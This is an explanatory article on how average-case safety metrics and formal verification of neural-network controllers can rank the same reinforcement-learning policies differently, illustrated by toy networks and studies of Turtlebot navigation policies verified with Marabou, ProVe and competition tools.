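# Why average-case safety metrics and formal verification can rank the same controllers differently

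## What the two kinds of safety measure compute

A controller is a function that maps what a system senses to what the system does next. In a car, it might take the distances to nearby obstacles and return a steering angle. Engineers can write this function by hand from the equations of motion or have an algorithm learn it from data, in which case it is usually a neural network. One common way to train the network is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, normally in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each. The algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total reward. Reinforcement learning researchers call the controller a policy.

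A controller can earn a high reward and still be unsafe, so comparing the safety of several controllers requires a separate measure. An evaluator can run each controller many times and average the results. Alternatively, the evaluator can use formal methods, which are techniques for proving things about programs, to try to prove that the controller behaves correctly in every situation in a stated set. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) describes this second approach, verification, as either guaranteeing a property over an infinite set of inputs or finding a counterexample. Both approaches produce scores that rank controllers, but a controller that ranks as safer on average can rank as less safe under verification.

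### Averages over runs

A run begins in a starting state s₀. The controller picks an action a₀, the system moves to a new state s₁, and this repeats until the system reaches the goal, crashes or runs out of time. To measure safety, the evaluator assigns a cost to each unsafe step, such as 1 for every step a car spends outside its lane, and adds up the costs. Cost is separate from the reward for doing the task, so a controller can have both high reward and high cost.

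The expected cost is the mean of this sum over all the runs the controller might produce, with likelier runs counting for more. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, write it as

J_C(π) = E[ C(s₀, a₀) + γ C(s₁, a₁) + γ² C(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π is the controller, C is the cost of one step, E is the mean over runs, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step a hundred steps into the run counts about 0.37 times as much as one at the start. When runs have a fixed length, an evaluator can omit the discount and count unsafe steps. Many safe reinforcement learning methods maximise the reward while trying to keep J_C below a chosen limit.

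To compute a success rate, the evaluator marks each run 1 if the controller reached the goal without breaking a rule and 0 if it did not, then takes the mean. For a collision rate, the evaluator also takes the mean, but marks a run 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there was not.

Even these two averages, expected cost and success rate, can rank controllers differently. Suppose one controller stays in the lane in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 200 steps outside it in the remaining run, while another leaves it for one step in every run. The first has the higher success rate (99% against zero), but the second has the lower expected cost (1 against 2).

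The averages all depend on a distribution of runs. Evaluators can't average over every possible run, so they draw a sample, and a state that the runs rarely enter adds little to the result, however badly the controller behaves there. The controller also affects the distribution, because its actions determine which states come next.

### Properties and the three answers of a verifier

Verification starts from a property, which Landers and Doryab state as an implication: if the input x lies in a region X, then the output f(x) must lie in an allowed set Y.

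*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Its network scores three actions (forward, left, right) and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle stands directly ahead, the robot must not go forward. The input region is a small box around the sensor reading for "obstacle ahead", wide enough to allow for noise, and the condition is that left or right must outscore forward everywhere in the box. Many papers, including this survey, usually let Y stand for the forbidden outputs. The verifier then searches for an input whose output is in Y, and the answer "satisfiable", or SAT, means that a violation exists.

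A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove that the property holds for the whole input region. It may succeed, or it may find a counterexample, which is an input on which the controller violates the property. If it runs out of time or its calculations are too coarse, it leaves the property undecided.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools in the field's yearly competition earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, settled 1,551. Both tools were given the same networks and properties, so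 an "undecided" result depends on the verifier as well as the controller.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. SobolBox, another entrant in the competition, is unsound. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs it can find, and reports that the property holds if those outputs satisfy the condition. The true extremes may lie further out, so its developer describes these positive answers as high-confidence but unsound.

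A verifier can also give wrong results because of bugs, even if its algorithm is sound. The organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which took fourth place, and one for α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, and the organisers did this for every one they received. Proofs can't yet be checked as easily, and Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

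Complete verifiers give definite answers but can take a long time. Most of the networks they check use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU neuron therefore has two cases, and an exact solver may have to consider every combination of cases, up to 2ⁿ for n neurons. Faster verifiers avoid this by over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly some that it cannot. If every output in this set meets the condition, so does the network, and the proof is sound. If some outputs in the set violate the condition, the alarm may be false, because the network may be unable to produce them.

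### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest over-approximation replaces each number in the network by an interval, and a network with two neurons is small enough to work through on paper. Let x, between 0 and 1, be a car's scaled distance from the lane centre, and let y be the steering command:

h₁ = ReLU(2x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Landers and Doryab set out the rules in general form. The lower end of a weighted sum's range is the sum of the smallest values its terms can take, and the upper end is the sum of the largest. Applying ReLU to both ends of its input range gives the ends of its output range.

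When x is in [0, 1], both 2x and h₁ lie in [0, 2]. The quantity 2x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The interval method calculates the lower bound on y from the smallest h₁ and the largest h₂, which gives 0 − 1 = −1. It calculates the upper bound from the largest h₁ and the smallest h₂, which gives 2 − 0 = 2. The resulting interval for y is [−1, 2].

The true range of y is narrower, [0, 1]. Up to x = 0.5, the second neuron is off and y = 2x, which climbs from 0 to 1. Beyond 0.5, both neurons are on and y = 2x − (2x − 1) = 1. The method overestimated the range because it let h₁ and h₂ vary independently, when both depend on the same x.

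The next question is whether the steering command stays at or below a given limit. Three choices of limit give three different outcomes.

With a limit of 0.8, the verifier can find a counterexample by checking only the midpoint, x = 0.5, where the command is 1.

With a limit of 1.5, the first pass is inconclusive because its upper bound is 2. The verifier can cut the input region in half and try again, a strategy known as branch and bound. On [0, 0.5] the bounds give y in [0, 1], which is within the limit. On [0.5, 1] they give [0, 2], which is not, so the verifier halves that piece too. On [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1] the bounds are both [0.5, 1.5]. The three remaining pieces cover the whole region and y stays within the limit on each, so the verifier has proved the property.

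The property is true with a limit of exactly 1, but this verifier will never prove it. On any piece of width w above x = 0.5, the upper bound is 1 + 2w, which exceeds 1 no matter how small w is. A solver that considers the two cases of the second neuron separately proves the property immediately, using the two-line argument above. Tools such as α,β-CROWN take an intermediate approach. They carry linear expressions in x through the network instead of intervals, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons, and they split where the bounds remain loose.

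Overlap causes the same problem when a property compares two outputs. Landers and Doryab give the example of a robot that must prefer left over right. If the bounds put the score for left in [0.25, 1.5] and the score for right in [0.3, 1.9], they don't show which score is larger. The verifier then has to tighten the bounds or stop without an answer.

### One decision or many

The verification described so far is open-loop. It checks a network's individual decisions across a region of inputs, but not what happens after them. Closed-loop verification computes where the controller and the system it steers can end up after many steps. Ladner and colleagues illustrate the difference with CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that does both. Checking that a noisy image is classified correctly is an open-loop problem, while checking that a car keeps a safe distance from others over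 time is a closed-loop one.

Neither check replaces the other. Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that a controller can be robust at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors compound over a long run. Conversely, a controller can make a forbidden choice in a state that the closed loop never enters.

In a closed-loop check, the verifier computes the reachable set, which is all the states the system can enter from a given set of starting states within a given number of steps. If the set contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe for that many steps. Computing the set exactly is usually infeasible. Landers and Doryab point out that checking t consecutive decisions of a network with n neurons is like checking one network with t × n neurons, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2ᵗⁿ. Verifiers over-approximate here too, and the excess from each step is included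 in the input to the next.

A toy system shows how fast the excess can build up. Let x be a vehicle's deviation from its path. At every step the controller applies a correction u = −x/2, making the new deviation x + u. This halves the deviation, so a vehicle that starts in [−1, 1] never leaves that range. A crude verifier that bounds x and u separately places u in [−0.5, 0.5] and x + u in [−1.5, 1.5], and each further step multiplies the width by 1.5. If deviations beyond 4 are unsafe, the verifier can prove safety for three steps, when its bound is 3.375. At the fourth step the bound reaches 5.06 and the proof fails, even though the system always stays safe.

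One way to avoid counting steps is to find a function E over the states, usually called a barrier certificate, that is positive in every unsafe state and zero or negative in every starting state, and that never increases from one step to the next. If such a function exists, the system can never reach an unsafe state. The proof has to check only one step, though over a much larger region of states. A benchmark in the 2026 competition, cersyve, combines the controller, the system's dynamics and a learned certificate of this general kind in a single network, so that an ordinary open-loop verifier can check closed-loop safety. Wu and colleagues instead prove safety for a finite number of steps. They concede that this guarantee is clearly weaker, but argue that certificates have been extremely hard to obtain for all but the simplest systems.

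A closed-loop proof relies on a model of the system, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Wu and colleagues assume that a known ReLU network describes how the vehicle or drone moves. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) uses a model learned from data and, as Landers and Doryab explain, adds an error margin estimated from held-out data. A proof then covers every motion the model allows within that margin, which may not include everything a physical vehicle can do.

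### Which methods exist now

The 2026 survey sorts the available methods by whether the guarantee is absolute or probabilistic, whether it covers one decision or many, and how strong it is.

Many tools can verify single decisions. Solvers such as Marabou and NeuralSAT translate the network and the property into logical or arithmetic constraints, and are sound and complete. Bound-propagation tools such as α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl are sound, but are complete only if they keep splitting the problem exhaustively or use an exact solver. PyRAT and NNV propagate sets through the network and, in the survey's classification, are sound but not complete. On controllers trained by reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues found that bound propagation consistently outperformed the exact solvers as the number of properties grew. A probabilistic variant, PT-LiRPA, does not provide certainty,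 but it bounds the chance of an unsafe action within the input region.

Another family of methods finds the whole set of inputs on which the controller fails, whereas an ordinary verifier stops at the first one. Computing this set exactly is slow. The survey reports that an exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, a small aircraft collision-avoidance task. PREMAP, which bounds the failing set with simpler shapes, covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds, and the sampling-based RF-ProVe covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

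Far fewer methods cover many decisions in a row. Only three entries in the survey's main table cover more than one step, and only one of those gives an absolute guarantee. It proves stability with learned Lyapunov functions, which are close relatives of barrier certificates. The text of the survey adds other methods, including reachability analysis of the kind described above, but the survey found no standard benchmark for comparing them. It lists controllers with memory, teams of controllers and transformer networks among the open problems. So when somebody calls a learned controller "verified", they most likely mean that a tool has checked single decisions of a fairly small network without memory.

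### The scores that verification yields

The simplest score is pass or fail on each property, or the number of properties passed. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) observe in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that a yes-or-no verifier gives no basis for choosing between two controllers once it has found a counterexample for each. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a controller that violates a property almost everywhere gets the same verdict as one that violates it only in extremely rare edge cases.

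The violation rate is the share of a property's input region, by volume, on which the controller breaks the property. With a limit of 0.8, the two-neuron network's steering command is too large for every x above 0.4, so the violation rate is 60%.

To compute the violation rate for a larger network, Marzari, Corsi and their co-authors use a verifier as a subroutine. The verifier first checks whether the region contains any violation. If it doesn't, the region counts as 0%. If it does, the verifier checks whether the region also contains any input on which the controller behaves correctly. If there is none, the region counts as 100%. If the region contains both kinds of input, they cut it in two and repeat the process on each piece. They then add up the sizes of the pieces that count as 100%. In their small worked example, 8,951 of the 10,201 input points on a grid break the rule, a violation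 rate of 87.7%.

This exact count soon takes too much computation, so most published violation rates are estimates, and it matters whether they are too high or too low. The tool ProVe over-approximates the unsafe region, so it tends to report too high a rate. CountingProVe, the approximate method that Marzari and colleagues propose for larger networks, returns a lower bound that holds with a stated probability.

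Closed-loop checks produce two further scores, and Wu and colleagues report both. The share of starting states proved safe is the percentage of the starting region that the verifier can prove safe for a chosen number of steps, K. The verified horizon is the largest number of steps for which the verifier can prove every starting state safe, so one small part of the starting region can lower it sharply. If 99% of the region is provably safe for 80 steps but the verifier can prove one corner safe for only 7, the share at K = 80 is 99% and the horizon is 7. Under either score, a state may go unproved because the controller really fails from it or because the verifier's bounds are too loose. For example, the toy vehicle above never fails, but its verified horizon under the crude verifier is 3.

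Wu and colleagues also give an average-case version of the first score. They draw ten million starting states at random, run the controller from each, and record the percentage of runs that stay safe. This percentage can be much higher than the share of states proved safe, because it includes states where no failure has been observed but failure hasn't been ruled out.

### Three controllers on a line

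The two scores can be compared using an invented example in which states are numbers from 0 to 1. In normal use, runs spend 99.9% of their time in [0, 0.5] and 0.1% above it, spread evenly within each part. The property is that the controller must act correctly in every state. Controller A errs from 0.10 to 0.12, and controller B errs everywhere above 0.5 up to 0.9. Each run lasts 100 steps, and each wrong action carries a penalty of 1.

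A's band covers 4% of the lower half (0.02 out of 0.5). Runs are almost always in the lower half, so A errs in 4.0% of visits. B's band covers 80% of the upper half, but runs are there only one time in a thousand, so B errs in 0.08% of visits.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per visit | 4.0% | 0.08% |
| Expected cost of a run | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| Verifier's answer | counterexample | counterexample |
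| Violation rate | 2% | 40% |

Controller B is fifty times safer than controller A by expected cost, but A is twenty times safer by violation rate. The two are equal on a pass-or-fail measure.

Both orders are correct, because the three scores summarise the same function in different ways. The function e(x) is 1 in states where a controller errs and 0 elsewhere. The error rate per visit is the average of e(x) with each state weighted by how often runs visit it. The violation rate is the average with every state weighted equally. Pass or fail is the maximum of e(x), which is 1 if the controller errs in any state. The error rate per visit suits someone who will operate the system under exactly these conditions and wants to know how many errors to expect. Someone who cannot say which states the system will meet has reason to care that B errs in two fifths of them.

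If runs spend a share q of their time in the upper half, A errs in 4% × (1 − q) of visits and B in 80% × q. These rates are equal when q is about 4.8%. B is safer on average below that value, and A is safer above it. At q = 50%, the visits cover the whole line evenly, and the error rates are 2% and 40%, the same as the violation rates. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that both controllers visit the same states, but a real controller's actions partly determine which states it visits.

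A test campaign could also miss B's fault. B makes 0.8 errors on average in a thousand independent visits, and the chance that it makes none is about 45%. If a campaign finds no errors, statistical methods can put an upper bound on B's failure rate but cannot show that it is zero.

Controller C is the two-neuron steering network from above, and a command greater than 1 counts as an error. C never makes one, so its error rate and true violation rate are both 0%. The verifier is the one that propagates intervals and splits the region in half. It proves C correct on the lower half of the line, but on the upper half it neither proves C correct nor finds a counterexample. It therefore establishes only that C's violation rate is between 0% and 50%.

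C's rank then depends on how the evaluator treats the open half. C comes first if only counterexamples count against a controller. If the evaluator instead gives credit only for proofs, all three controllers tie, since the verifier has proved the property for none of them. A cautious evaluator who treats every unproved state as unsafe gives C a score of 50% and ranks it last, behind B, which scores 40%, although B demonstrably fails and C does not. An exact solver would prove C safe in two short cases and return it to first place.

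## 780 navigation policies with equally high success rates

Controllers A and B have very different average scores, but an evaluator may also have to choose among controllers that all do well on average. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) studied 780 trained policies for a small wheeled robot, each of which had reached its target in at least 96% of its training runs. They then used a verifier to check every policy against six properties, and 778 broke at least one.

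### The robot and its training

The robot, a Turtlebot 3 research platform less than 20 cm long, has to drive to a target past obstacles without a map. At each step its network receives nine numbers. Seven are lidar distances of up to one metre, measured 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot, and the other two are the direction and distance of the target. The network has two layers of 16 ReLU neurons each and scores three actions: drive forward 5 cm, turn 30° left on the spot, or turn 30° right on the spot. Earlier work on the same task used 64 neurons per layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues chose the smaller design because it is quicker to verify, and found that it performed about as well.

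They trained the policies in a simulator. With d for the distance to the target, the reward at each step was

3 × (d before the step − d after the step) − 0.001

so the robot gained by getting closer and lost a little for every step it took. Reaching the target added 1 and hitting an obstacle subtracted 1. Training maximises the average of the total, so a collision that almost never happens in the simulator has almost no influence on the finished network.

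The group compared three training algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Reinforce adjusts the network directly, making actions that led to high reward more likely. PPO does the same, but it also uses a second network to estimate how promising each situation is, and it limits how far the policy can change in one update. The group trained each algorithm with 52 random seeds and kept five versions from each seed, saved at different points in training, which gives 260 policies per algorithm. Reinforce and PPO normally produce policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. To compare these policies with DDQN's, the group made them deterministic before verification.

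### Three collisions and three loops

Three of the properties concern a single decision. The forward-collision query describes a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and room to turn:

- the front lidar reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 m;
- the other six readings are between 0.2 and 1 m;
- the target can be in any direction, but the robot has not yet reached it.

The verifier searches these ranges for an input on which "forward" gets the highest score. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so a reading of 0.135 m means the body is already touching the obstacle. At a reading of 0.185 m, one 5 cm step forward closes the gap. The left-collision and right-collision queries place the obstacle 30° to one side of straight ahead, where the robot is still wide enough to hit it.

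A robot that only turns on the spot would pass all three collision checks but never reach its target. Amir and colleagues also wanted to check progress towards the target, but this is hard to express as a property without a map, so they checked instead that the robot cannot get stuck turning. A deterministic policy without memory chooses the same action whenever it receives the same inputs. The verifier therefore only has to find a sequence of turns that returns the robot to its starting inputs to show that it is stuck forever. In the alternating loop, the robot turns right, then left, and so on. In the left cycle and the right cycle, it turns the same way twelve times and completes a full circle.

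A query about several steps contains a copy of the network for each step, and it must specify how the inputs to each copy depend on those to the previous one. Otherwise the query would allow an obstacle to be in front of the robot at one step and gone at the next. The solution, called a sliding window, relies on the lidar beams being 30° apart, the same angle as one turn. Suppose the readings from left to right are l₁, l₂, …, l₇. After a right turn, they are l₂, l₃, …, l₈. Six distances have moved to the neighbouring beam and only l₈ is new. The distance to the target stays the same and its direction changes by 30°.

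If the robot then turns left, the window slides back to l₁, …, l₇. The alternating loop exists if the network chooses right on the first window and left on the second. These two steps have 14 lidar inputs but only eight different distances, which reduces the space the verifier has to search. The reduction is greater for a full circle, whose twelve steps have 84 lidar inputs. There are only twelve directions 30° apart, so twelve distances determine all 84 inputs.

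Even so, twelve copies of the network contain 384 neurons. The full-cycle queries usually took a few hours, while the alternating loop took minutes and the collision checks took seconds. The encoding also works only for turns on the spot, because a forward step changes every distance by an amount that depends on the obstacles' shape. A policy that drove the robot repeatedly around the same obstacle could therefore pass all six checks.

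### What counts as a violation

The verifier reported a violation only if a wrong action outscored the alternatives by a set margin. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so the group sampled about 4,000 ordinary decisions for each algorithm and measured the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. They set the margin at the 75th percentile of these gaps, which was 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. For the loops, they divided the margin by the number of steps.

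By this definition, about three quarters of a policy's ordinary decisions would have too narrow a margin to count. A policy that chooses to steer into an obstacle by a smaller margin passes the collision check, although the robot would still crash. The number of policies with a violation is therefore a minimum, and a pass shows only that the policy makes no clear-cut mistake of that kind.

### The order of the algorithms depends on the property

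Checking each of the 780 policies against six properties required 4,680 queries. The group ran them on the solver Marabou, with a limit of 12 hours per query. The table shows how many of the 260 policies trained with each algorithm had a violation that Marabou found, with the number of queries that ended without an answer in brackets.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 248 | 254 | 197 |
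| Left collision | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Right collision | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Left cycle | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Right cycle | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one collision property: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Of the 28 that passed all three collision checks, 26 failed on a loop. The remaining two both came from PPO.

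PPO has the fewest violations on every collision property, but Reinforce has fewer on the alternating loop (145 against PPO's 214). An evaluator therefore has to decide which fault matters more before judging which algorithm produces the safest policies. A crash damages the robot, whereas a robot turning on the spot only fails to arrive. Verification does not determine which fault is worse, and a single success rate hides the difference between them because both count as failures.

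Marabou timed out on 9.6% of all queries, and the queries that timed out were all about full cycles. Two more queries failed because of internal errors. Amir and colleagues exclude all these queries when they calculate how often policies enter a full cycle, which gives rates of 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. But Marabou gave no answer on 270 of DDQN's 520 cycle queries, compared with 113 for Reinforce and 68 for PPO. DDQN has fewer known violations than Reinforce, 112 compared with 125, but if every unanswered query were a violation, DDQN would have 382 and Reinforce 238. The results therefore don't show which of the two is worse. They do show that PPO has fewer violations than Reinforce, because PPO can have at most 124 and Reinforce has at least 125. PPO may not have fewer than DDQN, because 124 is more than DDQN's 112 known violations.

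Verification results also changed during training, even though all the saved versions had high success rates. For 21 DDQN seeds, 10 Reinforce seeds and one PPO seed, an earlier version avoided a full cycle and a later one did not. An engineer who trains a verified policy even a little longer has to verify it again.

### Choosing between the two survivors

A policy can be safe because it is too timid to be useful. The group measured this with a "bravery score". They placed an obstacle straight ahead, far enough away that the robot could safely move, and used the verifier to check whether the policy would ever choose "forward". They found the shortest distance at which it would, to the nearest centimetre, by binary search between 0.18 and 1 m. The bravery score is the inverse of this distance, so a policy that will move forward when closer to an obstacle scores higher.

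One of the two remaining policies could move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 0.42 m away. The other never did so when the obstacle was closer than 0.88 m. Amir and colleagues prefer the braver policy because it can take shorter paths and reach targets close to obstacles. The score is optimistic because it shows only that the policy moves forward for at least one combination of the other inputs at that distance. It may not do so for most of them.

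### Gradient search missed a third of the violations

Verification is slow, so the group also tested whether gradient search, which is faster, would have been enough. Gradient search starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most increases the score of the wrong action. It can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. The group ran it on all three collision properties with the same margins as the verifier. Each search started at the centre of the input region and took 40 steps of size 0.01.

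| Algorithm | Violations found by gradient search | Violations found by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 405 | 765 |
| Reinforce | 671 | 761 |
| PPO | 345 | 600 |
| Total | 1,421 | 2,126 |

Gradient search missed a larger share of violations for some algorithms than for others, and this matters more for ranking than the total number missed. It found 88% of the known violations for Reinforce but only 53% for DDQN. DDQN would therefore seem much safer than Reinforce if judged by gradient search alone, but the verifier found almost the same number of violations for both.

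This was a weak form of gradient search. The standard method moves each input by the step size at each step, so 40 steps of 0.01 can change an input by at most 0.4. Starting from the centre, that is just enough to reach the ends of most of the lidar ranges, but not the ends of the range for the target's direction, which runs from 0 to 1. More steps and several starting points would probably have found more violations, but they could not have proved, as the verifier did, that the remaining 214 collision queries have none.

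### What the robot trials confirm

Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot, and report that the ones the verifier had rejected did collide or get stuck. The verifier can use any combination of readings within the ranges, so a counterexample might describe a situation that never arises on a real floor. The trials show that at least some of the counterexamples can happen on a physical robot. The group published a video but no number of trials or collision rate, so the trials don't show how often a robot would meet such a situation if nobody had set it up.

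The 96% success rates suggest that ordinary runs seldom reach many of these situations, which can be quite specific. In one of the group's examples, the robot is stuck in an alternating loop, but with one more obstacle 30° to its left, the same policy drives to the target.

The study also doesn't show that the two policies that passed fail less often than the 778 it rejected. The group report success as a threshold and as an average for each algorithm, not for each policy. With a threshold of 96%, the pool could include one policy that fails in one run out of 25 and another that fails in one out of 1,000. Some of the rejected policies may therefore crash less often in ordinary use than the two that passed.

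The loop results are also limited to policies that always take the action with the highest score. A Reinforce or PPO policy that kept its random choices would leave the loop as soon as it picked a different action. The group note that for such policies their method can show that a violation is possible but not how likely it is.

### Later work on how often the faults matter

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by four of the seven researchers, provides some of the missing measurements. They used PPO to train five new navigation policies for a Turtlebot 4 with 15 lidar readings and continuous control of speed and turning. The robot collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary simulated runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started close to the policy's own counterexamples. Because the setup was different, these figures don't transfer directly to the 780 policies.

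The policy is therefore at least ten times as dangerous as usual at a counterexample, though most runs there still end without a crash. If passing close to a counterexample is as risky as starting there, no more than about one ordinary run in ten can pass close to one, because otherwise the ordinary collision rate would be higher than 2%.

The researchers then started the other four policies near the first policy's counterexamples. These policies collided in only 1% to 3% of runs, about their usual rate. The counterexamples were therefore due to a flaw in the first policy rather than unusually difficult starting positions. This supports the decision to check all 780 policies individually, since a counterexample for one policy is weak evidence about the others.

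Average-case testing can miss such faults. In a simpler grid world, the same researchers tested 25 policies for 500 runs each (about 120,000 moves per policy) and saw no collisions. The verifier still found unsafe inputs for every policy, and runs that started near those inputs ended in a collision about 1% to 2% of the time.

### A filter checked against average reward

The 2022 study did not test whether policies that pass a verifier perform better. Amir, Maayan and colleagues ran a test of this kind, with a different filter, in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024). For each of three tasks, they took 16 policies that had all earned high rewards in training and tried to predict which would still do well under new conditions. The Cartpole policies balance a pole on a moving cart and were tested on a longer, shifted track. The Mountain Car policies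 drive a car out of a valley and were tested with a harder start and a more distant goal. The Aurora policies control how fast a computer sends data over the internet and were tested under much heavier congestion.

The filter is based on the assumption that good policies tend to agree while bad ones go wrong in different ways, so it needs no rule about what a safe action is. For every pair of policies, the verifier finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the new input region. The filter averages these differences for each policy, removes the quarter of the policies that disagree most with the rest, and repeats. The researchers then ran all 16 policies under the new conditions and compared their average rewards. The last column below gives the chance that a random set of the same size as the one the filter kept would have contained only good policies.

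| Task | Good policies out of 16 | Policies kept | Bad policies kept | Chance of this at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2% |
| Mountain Car | 12 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Aurora | 7 | 3 | 0 | 6% |

Any one of these results might be luck, but all three together are unlikely to be. The filter also discarded seven of the twelve good policies in Mountain Car.

The researchers repeated the experiment with gradient search in place of the verifier. In Cartpole and Mountain Car, this left bad policies in under all three removal rules they tried. Comparing the policies on 1,000 random inputs worked for Cartpole, but sometimes left bad policies in for the other two tasks. The filter apparently has to find the largest disagreement in the whole region, and methods that take less computation can miss it.

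The evidence that a verifier can choose well among policies with equal average scores is stronger here than in the 2022 study. But the filter measured disagreement and the test measured reward, so it is still unknown whether a navigation policy that satisfies the six properties collides less often in ordinary runs.

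## Safety cost against the share of inputs that break a rule

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) compared four training methods on a Turtlebot 3. They measured safety cost, which rises when the robot runs into an obstacle, and violation rate, the share of inputs that break a rule. Their three rules forbid turning or driving towards a nearby obstacle. Overall, the two measures rank the four methods in almost the same order. But one method with about half the cost of ordinary training had a slightly higher violation rate on the rule against driving forward at an obstacle.

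### Splitting the region until each piece is decided

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, introduced ProVe, the tool that produced these violation rates. Like the exact count described earlier, ProVe splits the input region until it can classify each piece, but it uses interval bounds on the action scores to do so. A piece is safe if the forbidden action's upper bound is below the lower bound of some other action. The whole piece violates the rule if the forbidden action's lower bound is above the upper bound of every other action. ProVe halves any piece that meets neither condition.

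The two-neuron steering network from earlier breaks its limit of 0.8 for every x above 0.4, so its violation rate is 60%. Four rounds of halving split the input range into 16 pieces. The interval bounds prove that the six pieces from 0 to 0.375 are safe and that the nine from 0.4375 to 1 violate the rule. On the remaining piece, the command lies between 0.75 and 0.875, a range that includes the limit. These results put the violation rate between 56.25% and 62.5%. A fifth round raises the lower figure to 59.4%.

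Repeated halving always leaves one piece undecided, because that piece contains the crossing point 0.4. ProVe therefore stops at a minimum width, which Corsi and colleagues set to the precision of the lidar for their navigation robot. The main computational burden is the number of pieces. The robot in the 2023 study has 13 inputs, so halving every input once gives 8,192 pieces, and doing so twice gives about 67 million. To handle this, ProVe processes many pieces in parallel on a graphics card.

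### A hundred samples against a verifier

One can estimate the violation rate with much less computation by drawing random points from the region, running the network on each, and counting how often it picks the forbidden action. Marchesini and colleagues compared the two methods on ten policies saved at random moments during training.

| Rule | ProVe | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
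| Obstacle close in front: don't go forward | 81.48% | 81.0% | 81.17% |
| Obstacle close on the left: don't turn left | 73.9% | 73.5% | 73.65% |
| Obstacle close on the right: don't turn right | 74.2% | 73.6% | 73.68% |
| Mean | 76.53% | 76.00% | 76.17% |
| Mean computing time | about 157 s | about 0.053 s | about 0.060 s |

An estimate from 100 samples came within about half a percentage point of the verifier's result in roughly 1/3,000 of the time. At 10,000 samples, a gap of 0.36 points remains, which is probably not sampling noise. If the points were independent and evenly spread, chance would typically move the mean over ten policies and three rules by less than 0.1 points. The gap more likely arises because ProVe tends to report too high a rate.

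Sampling works well here because violations are common. If a policy broke a rule on only 0.01% of the region, 10,000 random samples would miss every violation about 37% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. Marchesini and colleagues accept that their estimate provides no guarantee about the policy, so they use it during training, when they need an answer at every step, and run ProVe on the finished policies.

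### Safe rates that fall while success stays high

An evaluator who can compute violation rates quickly can also track them during training. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) did this in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, before they had ProVe. Their method splits the region in the same way, but instead of calculating bounds on each piece, it runs the network on a few sampled points and uses the lowest and highest scores as the bounds.

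These bounds are too narrow because the true extremes usually lie between the samples. In one test, a network's output varied by 0.0091 over the whole input region, as estimated from ten million points. Twenty samples gave a range of 0.0063, while Neurify, a formal tool, gave 11. Neurify's bound is sound, but it is useless until the tool has cut the region into much smaller pieces. With the sampled bounds, two actions' scores can look separate when they overlap, so the method can label a piece safe even though the policy breaks the rule somewhere inside it. This is why the researchers call the method semi-formal.

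The researchers trained policies with five random seeds on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a Turtlebot 3 to a target without a map, and moving a robot arm. The Turtlebot drove at constant speed and chose only whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its rules required it to turn right if obstacles were close on the left and in front, and to turn left if they were close on the right and in front. They plotted the success rate, or the reward for the pole, alongside the safe rate, which is the share of the region where the policy obeys the rules.

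The safe rate was high at the start of training on all three tasks, before the policies could do any of them. Corsi and colleagues found that the untrained agents stayed still or close to where they started. The robot arm's rules show why a useless policy can score so well. The arm has six joints and 12 actions, and each action has one rule against using it when the joint is already at its limit. An arm that always chose the same action would break that action's rule wherever it applies but never break the other 11, for a safe rate of 92%.

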